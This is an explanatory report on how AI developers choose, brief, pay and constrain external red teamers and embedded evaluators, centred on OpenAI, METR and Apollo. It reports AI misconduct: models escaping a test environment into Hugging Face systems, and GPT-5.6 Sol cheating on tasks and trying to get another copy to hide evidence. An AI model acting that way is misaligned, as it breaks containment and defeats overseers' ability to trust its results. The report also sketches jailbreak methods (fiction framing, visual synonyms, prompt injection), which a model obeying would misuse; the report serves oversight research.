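# Who chooses the external red teamers of AI models, and how the choice shapes what they find

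## What external red teaming is and what has to be decided to set it up

In external red teaming, people from outside an AI company probe and attack its models to find flaws and harmful behaviour. Developers mostly arrange it before they release a model, and they often summarise the results in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The outsiders can be virologists, hackers, lawyers, specialist firms, government institutes or ordinary users. The developer usually picks them and decides what they will look at. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, warned that loosely defined exercises of this kind turn companies into gatekeepers of their own accountability. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that internal teams generally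 make the first choice of what to test because they know the model and have seen the early results.

### Red teaming, benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

The term "red teaming" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was calling the side that played the Soviet Union in its exercises the "red team". Computer security borrowed the term, and AI companies took it from computer security, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. For example, a tester asks a chatbot how to make a poison and gets a refusal. The tester then presents the question as a scene in a crime novel, tries again in another language, and keeps going until the chatbot answers or the time runs out.

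A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. For example, an evaluator might send the same 500 harmful requests to five chatbots and count the refusals. The requests stay the same whatever a chatbot does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, from red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial.

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can do something under given conditions. For example, an evaluator might give the model a laboratory protocol containing a mistake and record how often the model finds the mistake. The evaluator wants the model to perform as well as it can and does not need to trick it.

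An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation follows a standard or a rule. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor could do much of that work without prompting a model. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may share less about their weak points.

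In practice, the line between red teaming and other kinds of testing is blurry. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated, meaning that software or another AI model wrote the attacks. When a program sends thousands of prompts to a model and counts the successful attacks, the result looks much like a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also describes this overlap. The target can also be something other than a model. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

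### Outsiders, attackers and experts

Internal red teamers work for the developer. Microsoft has such a team, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes its attacks on more than a hundred of the company's products. Ahmad and colleagues find internal teams useful early on, for deciding where external testers should focus, and in cases where trade secrets or legal problems make outside access impractical. They want external testers because they have knowledge the company lacks, and because people trust results more when the testers have fewer real or perceived conflicts of interest.

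An external red teamer is anyone, paid or unpaid, who red-teams a model without being employed by its developer. This is a much weaker condition than independence, since a contractor who hopes for another contract is still external. *Organization Matters* (2025) gives some idea of the range of people who do red teaming. The 17 people it interviewed about red teaming in China included company staff, outsourced testers, university researchers and an expert in crisis management. Two of them mentioned that what they tested depended on the client or on internal assignments.

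External testers also bring two different skills. Skilled attackers know how to get past a model's defences. For example, one group of OpenAI's testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures from the image generator DALL-E by asking for "visual synonyms", things that look like the forbidden content. Domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of a field, such as virology, law or a region's politics. OpenAI had scientists judge how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols, a task that requires experience running experiments.

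Skill at attacking a model and expertise in a subject don't substitute for each other. An attacker may extract a recipe without knowing whether it would work, while a virologist who could easily tell may give up at the first refusal. The developer can help the virologist by providing a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. An attacker's lack of expertise is harder to make up for, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because the more capable a model is, the more a person has to know to judge whether its answer is dangerous.

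### Seven decisions

**Who takes part.** The appointing party chooses the team, and that choice does much to determine what the exercise finds. Feffer and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, looked at six exercises and found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds (paid online workers or visitors to an event), and language models set to attack other models. The crowds had little time and focused on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may not have been tested at all. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that engineers from a rival company, academics and advocates for underserved patients would each find different problems in a healthcare chatbot.

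**Scope** means the risks, model versions and parts of the system that testers may examine. Designers usually set it by writing a threat model, a description of who might do what harm with the system and how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a smooth talker getting a clerk to open the door gives the team personnel files. A team with lockpicks can fail to get in even though a clerk could still be talked into opening the door. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outside assessors to test, along with seven principles for the work.

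Setting up external red teaming also means deciding which version of the model the testers get. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it is able to do, while testing the finished product shows what a user could get out of it. Results from a version halfway through development may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Until recently, outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. That year, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo argues that testing only the final version could not have caught this incident, because the trouble started much earlier in development.

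Whoever sets up the red teaming has to decide what goes in the brief, which is the set of instructions, background information and reporting rules that testers receive. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues found thirteen ways in which instructions vary, including how precisely they name a risk and whether they define harm. They then took five real briefs, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite them to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version, making 22,500 attacks in total on five target models. Briefs that named the risk very broadly or very exactly led to more successful attacks than briefs in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when briefs gave examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly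 defined it.

It is unclear how far this applies to people, since the attacker was a language model reading instructions meant for humans. A success rate is also a poor measure of how many kinds of harm were tried. But the researchers' conclusion that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery" hardly depends on the experiment, because testers whose brief mentions only ricin are unlikely to report a problem with gambling addiction.

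**How they are paid.** Human testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed worked for fixed fees, for prize money or out of a wish to make AI safer. Who pays them and on what conditions probably matters more than the form of payment. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and practitioners ask that evaluators accept no payment that depends on what they find, and that they have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. One way to provide this is pooled funding, in which companies or governments pay into a common fund so that no developer pays its own tester directly.

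**Who may publish.** Charnock and colleagues describe a scale of disclosure that runs from no public information, through a bare statement that a review took place and then a summary, to a detailed report. Developers often keep a right to review a report before publication, which can mean anything from reading a draft to redacting, delaying or refusing it. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator would note whether the redactions affect the conclusions. In practice, the public saw specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found in only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey.

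**Who can end the engagement.** A fixed end date makes planning easier, but it can cut off a promising line of inquiry. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They spent six because OpenAI agreed to two further visits. Had it declined, the questions they still had after their early drafts would have stayed open. Uninvited researchers are in a weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how they can lose access to a model, or face legal threats, for probing it at all. Who can start an engagement also matters because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a developer free to commission a review whenever it likes may do so when it expects favorable results.

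### One holder or several

A single party can hold all seven powers. For example, a developer could invite twenty contractors for two weeks, give them a list of risks and a nearly finished model, pay them by the hour, require them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and be able to switch off their accounts at any time.

The powers can also be divided. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, which makes them embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic chose METR and controls the access, while METR publishes the results of its assessments. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Their access has agreed limits, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may tell the public what those limits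 are. Under the Illinois law, the state requires an audit, but the developer still hires the auditor.

These divisions may be less real than they appear. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the company side controls the terms however evaluators become involved. That seems right for the voluntary arrangements. METR can publish because Anthropic agreed to let it, and a company that agreed this year can decline next year. Such permission is still useful, but it gives evaluators less power than they would have if the decision had never been the developer's.

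There are four main proposals for who should hold the first of the seven powers, the choice of testers:

- The developer picks whomever it wants.
- A public authority, such as a government AI institute, picks the testers or does the testing itself.
- Somebody draws the tester by lottery from a list of qualified candidates, so that the company cannot pick.
- An open call lets in anyone, or anyone who meets published conditions.

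None of these settles the other six decisions. A tester drawn by lot can still be given two days, a narrow brief and a gagging clause, so how much the choice of tester matters by itself is a separate question.

### Nobody looked, or somebody looked and reported less

People who distrust testers chosen by the developer tend to have one of two things in mind, and often both at once.

The first worry is that the choice of testers will narrow threat coverage, which is the share of the ways a model could cause harm that the testing examines. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as a view of the entire "harm surface", meaning all of those ways. Coverage narrows when the chosen testers leave out threats that other testers would have examined. Because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm, the share cannot be calculated. It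 is possible, though, to compare two exercises, or to notice afterward that nobody had planned to test for a particular harm.

The second worry is softened findings, which are results that reach the reader as milder, vaguer or less certain than the tester's evidence warrants, or that never reach the reader at all. The usual explanation is that evaluators need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which puts them under quiet pressure to avoid damaging conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this argument, and Charnock and colleagues add two other sources of pressure, the hope of future work and friendships with the developer's staff. These arguments are about incentives, and it would take evidence to show whether testers actually give in to the pressure.

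Either problem can occur without the other. Red teamers can report their findings honestly and still have poor coverage. Suppose a developer hires eight security researchers to test a new chatbot for a month. They get it to write working malware and describe this in a blunt report, which the developer publishes unchanged. But all eight work only in English, and none of them thinks to check how the chatbot talks to a fourteen-year-old who has stopped eating.

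Suppose an evaluation firm gets six months, a helpful-only model and permission to test for any risk. Its biologists find that in nine of twenty attempts, the model corrects a serious error in a protocol for growing a pathogen. The firm's contract is up for renewal, and its final report describes the result as "occasional provision of relevant technical information". The coverage is excellent, but readers of the report can't tell what the biologists found.

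A tester who expects the client to dislike a finding about election lies might write it up gently, which counts here as a softened finding, or might never run the test, which counts as a loss of coverage. The motive is the same, but an outsider has to detect them differently. With the transcripts, the outsider can compare what testers saw with what they reported. A skipped test leaves no transcript, so the outsider has to work from the list of invited testers, their brief and whatever harms turn up later.

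## How developers recruit, scope, brief and pay individual experts

Part of that information is public for OpenAI's models. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues explained how the company runs a red-teaming campaign, a single effort to test one model or one kind of risk. OpenAI's system cards describe particular campaigns. Other developers may recruit, brief and pay people differently.

### From a list of worries to a set of tests

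A campaign starts inside the company, where staff turn their threat model into a list of areas that outsiders should test. They consider early results, problems with older models, how they expect people to use the product, and world events. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives that year's elections as an example of such events.

Ideally, each area comes with some starting questions. For law, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether the model has become overconfident and whether it invents more citations than before. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences and the models' ability to do AI research among the testing areas for the o1 models.

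OpenAI then looks for people who match the list. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it cared more about bias and misleading pictures. Ahmad and colleagues also want testers to differ in education, age, gender, location and language. OpenAI counts lived experience as expertise. For example, a person with low vision may know better than an engineer whether a model describes photographs usefully.

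The company lists what to test before it recruits the testers, so its guess about where the problems lie affects whom it invites. Ahmad and colleagues expect the testers to refine or broaden the list once they start work. That helps, but a chemist is more likely to suggest another chemistry test than a test of how the model talks to people with eating disorders.

Next, the company chooses which version of the model the testers will get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

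- An early version without safeguards gives a first idea of what the model can do. It is often clumsy, because it hasn't yet had the training that makes a model useful, so it can make the final model look weaker than it will be. It also reveals nothing about how safe the product is.
- A version with some safeguards shows whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what new abilities the later training has given it. The filters around the model may not exist yet, so an attack that works here could still fail in the product.
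- A nearly finished version, with safeguards in both the model and the system around it, lets testers attack the filters as well. It may still lack the monitoring and the account bans that real users would face.
- The released product has all of its safeguards in place, but by the time testers find a problem in it, users may have found it too.

A single campaign can include several versions of a model, and the company can manually test some of what those versions leave out. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company sent the staff who police its users two days of testers' conversations with ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been testing on those days. This tested the bans, which would otherwise have gone untested in a pre-release version.

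### Open-ended and structured briefs

Testers need a brief and access to the model. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of brief. An open-ended brief lets testers explore freely, which suits a search for new risks. A structured brief sets out the areas to test and the threat models in advance, and often specifies how testers should report their findings.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a campaign with a fairly open brief. The company recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and encouraged them to use their own judgment in looking for ways the model could help someone plan a violent attack. They tried topics such as the security of sensitive sites and how to make deadly weapons. Each prompt went to both GPT-5 and the older o3, with the names hidden, and the testers rated which answer was safer. They chose GPT-5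 about 65% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was safer than o3 on these topics, but a comparison can't show whether either model was safe enough.

The biology campaign for ChatGPT Agent had a much tighter brief. Sixteen testers each picked a scoring sheet, which listed content that would help someone build a biological weapon, and tried to get the model to produce as much of it as possible. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before release, the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the answer. It doesn't report how often it overruled the score in this way.

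A scoring sheet makes results easy to count and compare, but it covers only the dangers listed on it. With an open brief, testers may find something nobody had thought of, but the company then has to work out how serious it is and whether it would happen again.

The interface also influences how testers work. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages people to explore, while a data-labelling tool steers them into set tasks. A third option is an API, which lets the tester's own software send prompts to the model. An API is more useful to a programmer who wants to try a thousand variations of an attack than to a historian who has never written code.

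### What happens to a finding

Testers usually record their findings in a set format. A typical entry contains the prompt and the model's answer, the type of harm, a rating such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for the rating.

Company staff then compare the examples with OpenAI's rules for its models. Some examples break a rule, but when no rule applies, staff have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company makes the final decision, but Ahmad and colleagues also want outsiders to set risk thresholds and somebody to hold developers accountable for the problems testers find.

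A finding can also become an automated test. In an open-ended campaign on DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like some of theirs, then used GPT-4 to check that the system refused each request or rewrote it into something acceptable before generating an image. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a test that detects when the model uses a voice other than its approved ones.

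Developers can reuse these tests after a campaign ends. OpenAI built a set of difficult prompts from the biology campaign for ChatGPT Agent. The older o4-mini model answered about 78% of them safely, and ChatGPT Agent about 88%. The following month, OpenAI ran the same set on GPT-5 without any new work from testers, and GPT-5 answered about 92% safely. But this score only measures how safely GPT-5 responds to attacks that people devised for an earlier model, and new testers might have tried different ones.

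### The Red Teaming Network

OpenAI used to find its testers separately for each major release. In 2023 it invited applications to a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. The OpenAI announcement lists 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, finance, law and linguistics. Applicants didn't need technical skills or experience with AI. The company looked for:

- expertise or experience in a relevant field
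- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including people from underrepresented groups
- a spread of countries
- fluency in more than one language.

Applications to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network closed on 1 December 2023, though the company said it might reopen them. Anyone could apply, but OpenAI chose who joined. It also chooses among the members for each project, so a member might hear nothing for several releases in a row. Members may commit as little as five to ten hours a year.

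OpenAI pays members for the time they spend on projects, but the announcement gives no rates. Members sign non-disclosure agreements, and their work for OpenAI may stay confidential indefinitely, though they can still publish their other research. Pay for five or ten hours a year is unlikely to be a large part of anyone's income, so most members probably depend on OpenAI's money much less than a firm whose business is testing models would.

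In the announcement, OpenAI also promises to emphasise "new perspectives" in later campaigns, but it has sometimes preferred experience. All 16 testers in the biology campaign for ChatGPT Agent came from the network, had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety campaigns for the company. It makes sense to invite such people back, since they know the subject and don't need much time to learn how the model's defences work. However, they may also keep returning to the kinds of attack that worked for them before.

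OpenAI contracted 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks in the GPT-5 API. About half had substantial experience of attacking its models, and the company chose the others for their background in computational biology. They worked for ten days, spent about 380 hours in total and shared discoveries in a chat channel. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information specific enough to be of practical use to someone making a biological weapon, and said its monitoring system would have blocked all three. It gives no separate results for the two groups, so readers cannot tell whether the newcomers found things that the experienced testers missed, though sharing discoveries would have made the groups harder to compare.

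### Asking experts for their judgment

OpenAI also runs subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how useful it was. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contrasts this with red teaming, a term the company uses to mean trying to break particular safeguards. A biologist doing this probing might ask the model to help plan an experiment from beginning to end, then judge how far its advice would have taken a beginner.

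OpenAI's system card for o1 describes six biology experts who used the model over a week to answer long questions about biological risks. All six found that it sped up their searches, and two said it significantly helped them find information they wouldn't have found online.

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to test ChatGPT Agent for three to five hours each. They used a helpful-only version of the model, so they didn't have to spend that time getting past refusals. They tried tasks such as finding and correcting laboratory protocols, downloading genomes and using biological design software.

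On average, the experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They found its answers close to expert level on tasks that mainly required knowledge, and weaker when it had to operate other tools. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still lack practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could make even a fairly experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

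This kind of detail is hard to get from a benchmark, because recognising a mistake that would waste three months takes laboratory experience. But the whole panel spent only 21 to 35 hours with the model, and the experts estimated what other people could do with it without watching any beginners try.

In its 2025 post, OpenAI says that a panel did the same for GPT-5 and that the system cards for both launches include the results. However, the GPT-5 card's sections on red teaming and biological risk don't describe such a panel, so readers can't learn from them how many experts took part or for how long.

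The post also sets out general terms for outside assessors, including these experts. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers them all money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for reassuring findings but doesn't guarantee that any expert will be invited to the next panel.

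### Beginners from a supplier

Sometimes a developer needs testers who know little about the subject being tested. To find out whether ChatGPT Agent would help a would-be attacker with no training in biology, OpenAI first tried its method on members of the Red Teaming Network from other fields. It then had a commercial supplier organise a group of contractors with backgrounds in science, technology or mathematics, but not biology. This let OpenAI decide what kind of person it wanted and leave the recruiting to the supplier. In its account of the study, OpenAI doesn't name the supplier or say what the contractors earned.

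The participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent. Each then took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one about the poison abrin and one about anthrax. They could use search engines in both quizzes but ChatGPT Agent in only one.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
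| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the model did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions. It had designed the study to detect a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call medium to large. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and the abrin scores are consistent with one.

Taken alone, the beginners' quiz results might suggest that ChatGPT Agent is little help with dangerous biology, while the experts' ratings would probably worry a reader more. The choice of people may explain part of the difference, but the model version could explain a lot of it too. The experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answered everything, while the beginners used a pre-release version of the product. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to give the helpful-only model to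 beginners as well.

### Clinicians and mental health

Harm to a distressed user is much harder to score than a recipe for a poison. A reply that comforts one person may encourage another to stop seeing friends, and the damage may appear only after weeks of conversation. Clinicians have seen how such problems develop, so they are obvious candidates for this testing.

OpenAI has two groups that advise it on mental health, the Global Physician Network and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its 2025 post lists them alongside its red teaming, as a separate activity. Advising on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user is also a different job from trying to make it respond badly. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it recruits the members, how many there are or whether it pays them.

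Physicians have a clearer role in checking test questions. For three of the health tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5, at least two physicians had validated each example. One test measured how often the model failed to tell users that their situation might be urgent.

OpenAI has turned to simulated users to test its models in long conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated users that react to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong slowly, as a real one might. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Simulations can produce far more conversations than any group of psychiatrists could, without anyone having to read distressing material for hours. But if the policies omit some kind of harm, the score won't measure it, though a psychiatrist reading the same conversations might notice it.

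According to the GPT-5 card, the red team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found that GPT-5 could do better at recognising and responding to some situations in which a person seems to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI adds that its own tests of earlier models had found something similar. The four priorities that OpenAI names for its external campaigns on GPT-5 do not include mental health. They are violent attacks, jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection (hiding instructions for the model in a web page or document).

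### What the system cards disclose about testers

OpenAI reported that more than 400 external testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5. That averages roughly 12 hours each, though individual hours may have varied widely. The 19 biologists who attacked the API spent about 20 hours each. The table shows what OpenAI has disclosed about some of the groups.

| Group | Who they were | Time spent | What they tested |
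|---|---|---|---|
| o1 expert panel | 6 biology experts | Over one week | o1, in conversation |
| ChatGPT Agent expert panel | 7 experts in biosafety and biosecurity | 3 to 5 hours each | A helpful-only model |
| ChatGPT Agent biology campaign | 16 network members with relevant PhDs | Not given | The product before release, with safeguards |
| GPT-5 attack planning | 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security | Not given | GPT-5 and o3 side by side |
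| GPT-5 API jailbreaks | 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours in total | GPT-5 through the API |
| Microsoft's tests of GPT-5 | More than 70 Microsoft staff | Several weeks | Several versions of GPT-5 |

OpenAI's account of the GPT-5 campaigns gives both a number and a professional background for only two groups of individually recruited testers, 44 people in all. It gives no countries or languages for them, even though OpenAI looks for both when it recruits. The account doesn't show whether anyone tested GPT-5 in Swahili, or whether any of the 400 had worked with children. The table's descriptions of the groups don't include pay either.

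Microsoft's testers count as external because OpenAI doesn't employ them, although their employer has a large financial stake in OpenAI's success. They covered 18 areas of harm, including emotional dependence on the model and bad advice, and used software to hold almost a million hostile conversations with the model. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the 70 people worked, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on human judgment rather than the software.

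OpenAI has also automated some of its red teaming. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, attacker models wrote the prompts in the company's standard jailbreak test. Some of the difficult requests in other tests still come from human testers' work. As this continues, readers will be less able to judge how thorough a campaign was from the number of people in it, and will need to know more about what those people did that the software couldn't.

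### Limits, and what testers gain and lose

Ahmad and colleagues treat red teaming as only a partial check on a model. It takes a lot of time and money, which smaller developers may not have, and the results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models after release. In its response to NIST, OpenAI adds that expert red teaming aims for breadth over depth. Testers can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often ordinary users would receive it or how much damage it would do. Measuring frequency and damage takes further tests, which can start from the testers' examples.

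Red teaming can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and view harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lost productivity, and are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. These are often the people a company most wants for the work. For example, someone who has received racist abuse may be quick to spot a coded insult, but would then have to spend days getting a model to produce more of them. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but give no figures on how often testers are harmed.

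Good testers also produce dangerous knowledge, because a new jailbreak is useful both to the company that wants to fix it and to anyone who wants to misuse the model before the flaw is fixed. This is a reason for some confidentiality, at least until the company has fixed the problem, but a weaker reason for keeping a finding secret indefinitely.

Ahmad and colleagues call the last problem "picking early winners". Testers often have research or business interests of their own, and they see a new model before their competitors do. A scientist who spends two weeks with an unreleased model can start planning a paper on it, and the founder of a start-up can work out which product ideas it makes possible. They keep this knowledge even when a non-disclosure agreement stops them from publishing it. The Red Teaming Network asks for people without conflicts of interest, but early access can create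 one.

Testers aren't the only people who get early access to a model. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), so a tester's head start may be smaller than it looks. But early access is still part of a tester's reward, and the developer decides who gets it. For someone who works five hours a year for an hourly fee, an early look at the next model could easily be worth more than the fee.

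## How developers engage evaluation organisations

An organisation whose main work is testing AI has more at stake in its dealings with a developer than a biologist who helps for ten days. METR and Apollo need access to each new generation of models, and they publish findings under their own names. Developers used to engage such organisations mainly through confidentiality contracts. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began arranging for some of these organisations to work inside their companies.

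### The contract terms OpenAI published

OpenAI's November 2025 post on its terms for outside assessors also describes the work it gives to organisations, some of which test models. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived people, how well it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at hacking. OpenAI coordinated the testing, and the teams applied their own methods. Some teams had versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

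Other organisations review OpenAI's own tests. In 2025 the company released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst an attacker could do. It then asked outsiders to criticise the method and the results, and published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the big AI companies could have run such an experiment. That is probably true, but reviewers who can't rerun an experiment have to trust the developer's data.

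The post ends with excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with assessors. Their definition of confidential information covers the terms of the contract, the assessor's own results, and almost everything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business and technology. Assessors may still share what was already public, what they already knew, and what they hear from someone else who is free to tell them.

Anything that an unreleased model writes is confidential too, along with any work the assessor bases on it. This depends on whether that version of the model is public when the assessor wants to publish. Suppose an assessor tests an early version in May and gets detailed advice on poisoning a water supply. OpenAI then adds safeguards and releases the finished model in July. The assessor can now test the public model and write about that, but the May version's answers stay confidential unless OpenAI gives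 written permission, because that version was never released.

Assessors keep the right to use their results for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. Before publishing, they must send OpenAI the material and get its written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer.

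One excerpt lifts most of the confidentiality after two years, when few people may still use the model, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research on versions that are already public. An assessor may disclose what a court or a law requires, but must try to keep the disclosure small and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

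OpenAI offers organisations the same payment terms as individual experts, and no part of the payment depends on the results. The excerpts don't cover who can end a contract or on what grounds.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In an opening note on independence, METR explains that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

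OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), along with the model's raw chain of thought. It also answered a questionnaire about risks and told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can finish about half the time. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

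METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI could have blocked publication of this conclusion. METR acknowledges that the company could legally have stopped it from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions and did not adjust its tone. The report includes findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. The approval clause therefore did not keep bad news out of this report. But the understanding depended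 on both sides respecting it, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, so that its timing would not depend on model releases.

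### How METR pays for its work and keeps secrets

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

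METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. It does accept a lot of free access to the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, but doesn't disclose how much this access is worth. Because AI companies don't fund its salaries, METR could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer, but it couldn't test that developer's unreleased models without permission.

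Working with competing companies also requires secrecy inside METR. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have some reason to want these precautions, because earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

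### The pledges of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face made testing a nearly finished model look inadequate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

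In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies made a separate pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed the accord. A company could do that without hosting anyone in its offices, so this pledge is much easier to fulfil than a promise of employee-like access.

When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from it.

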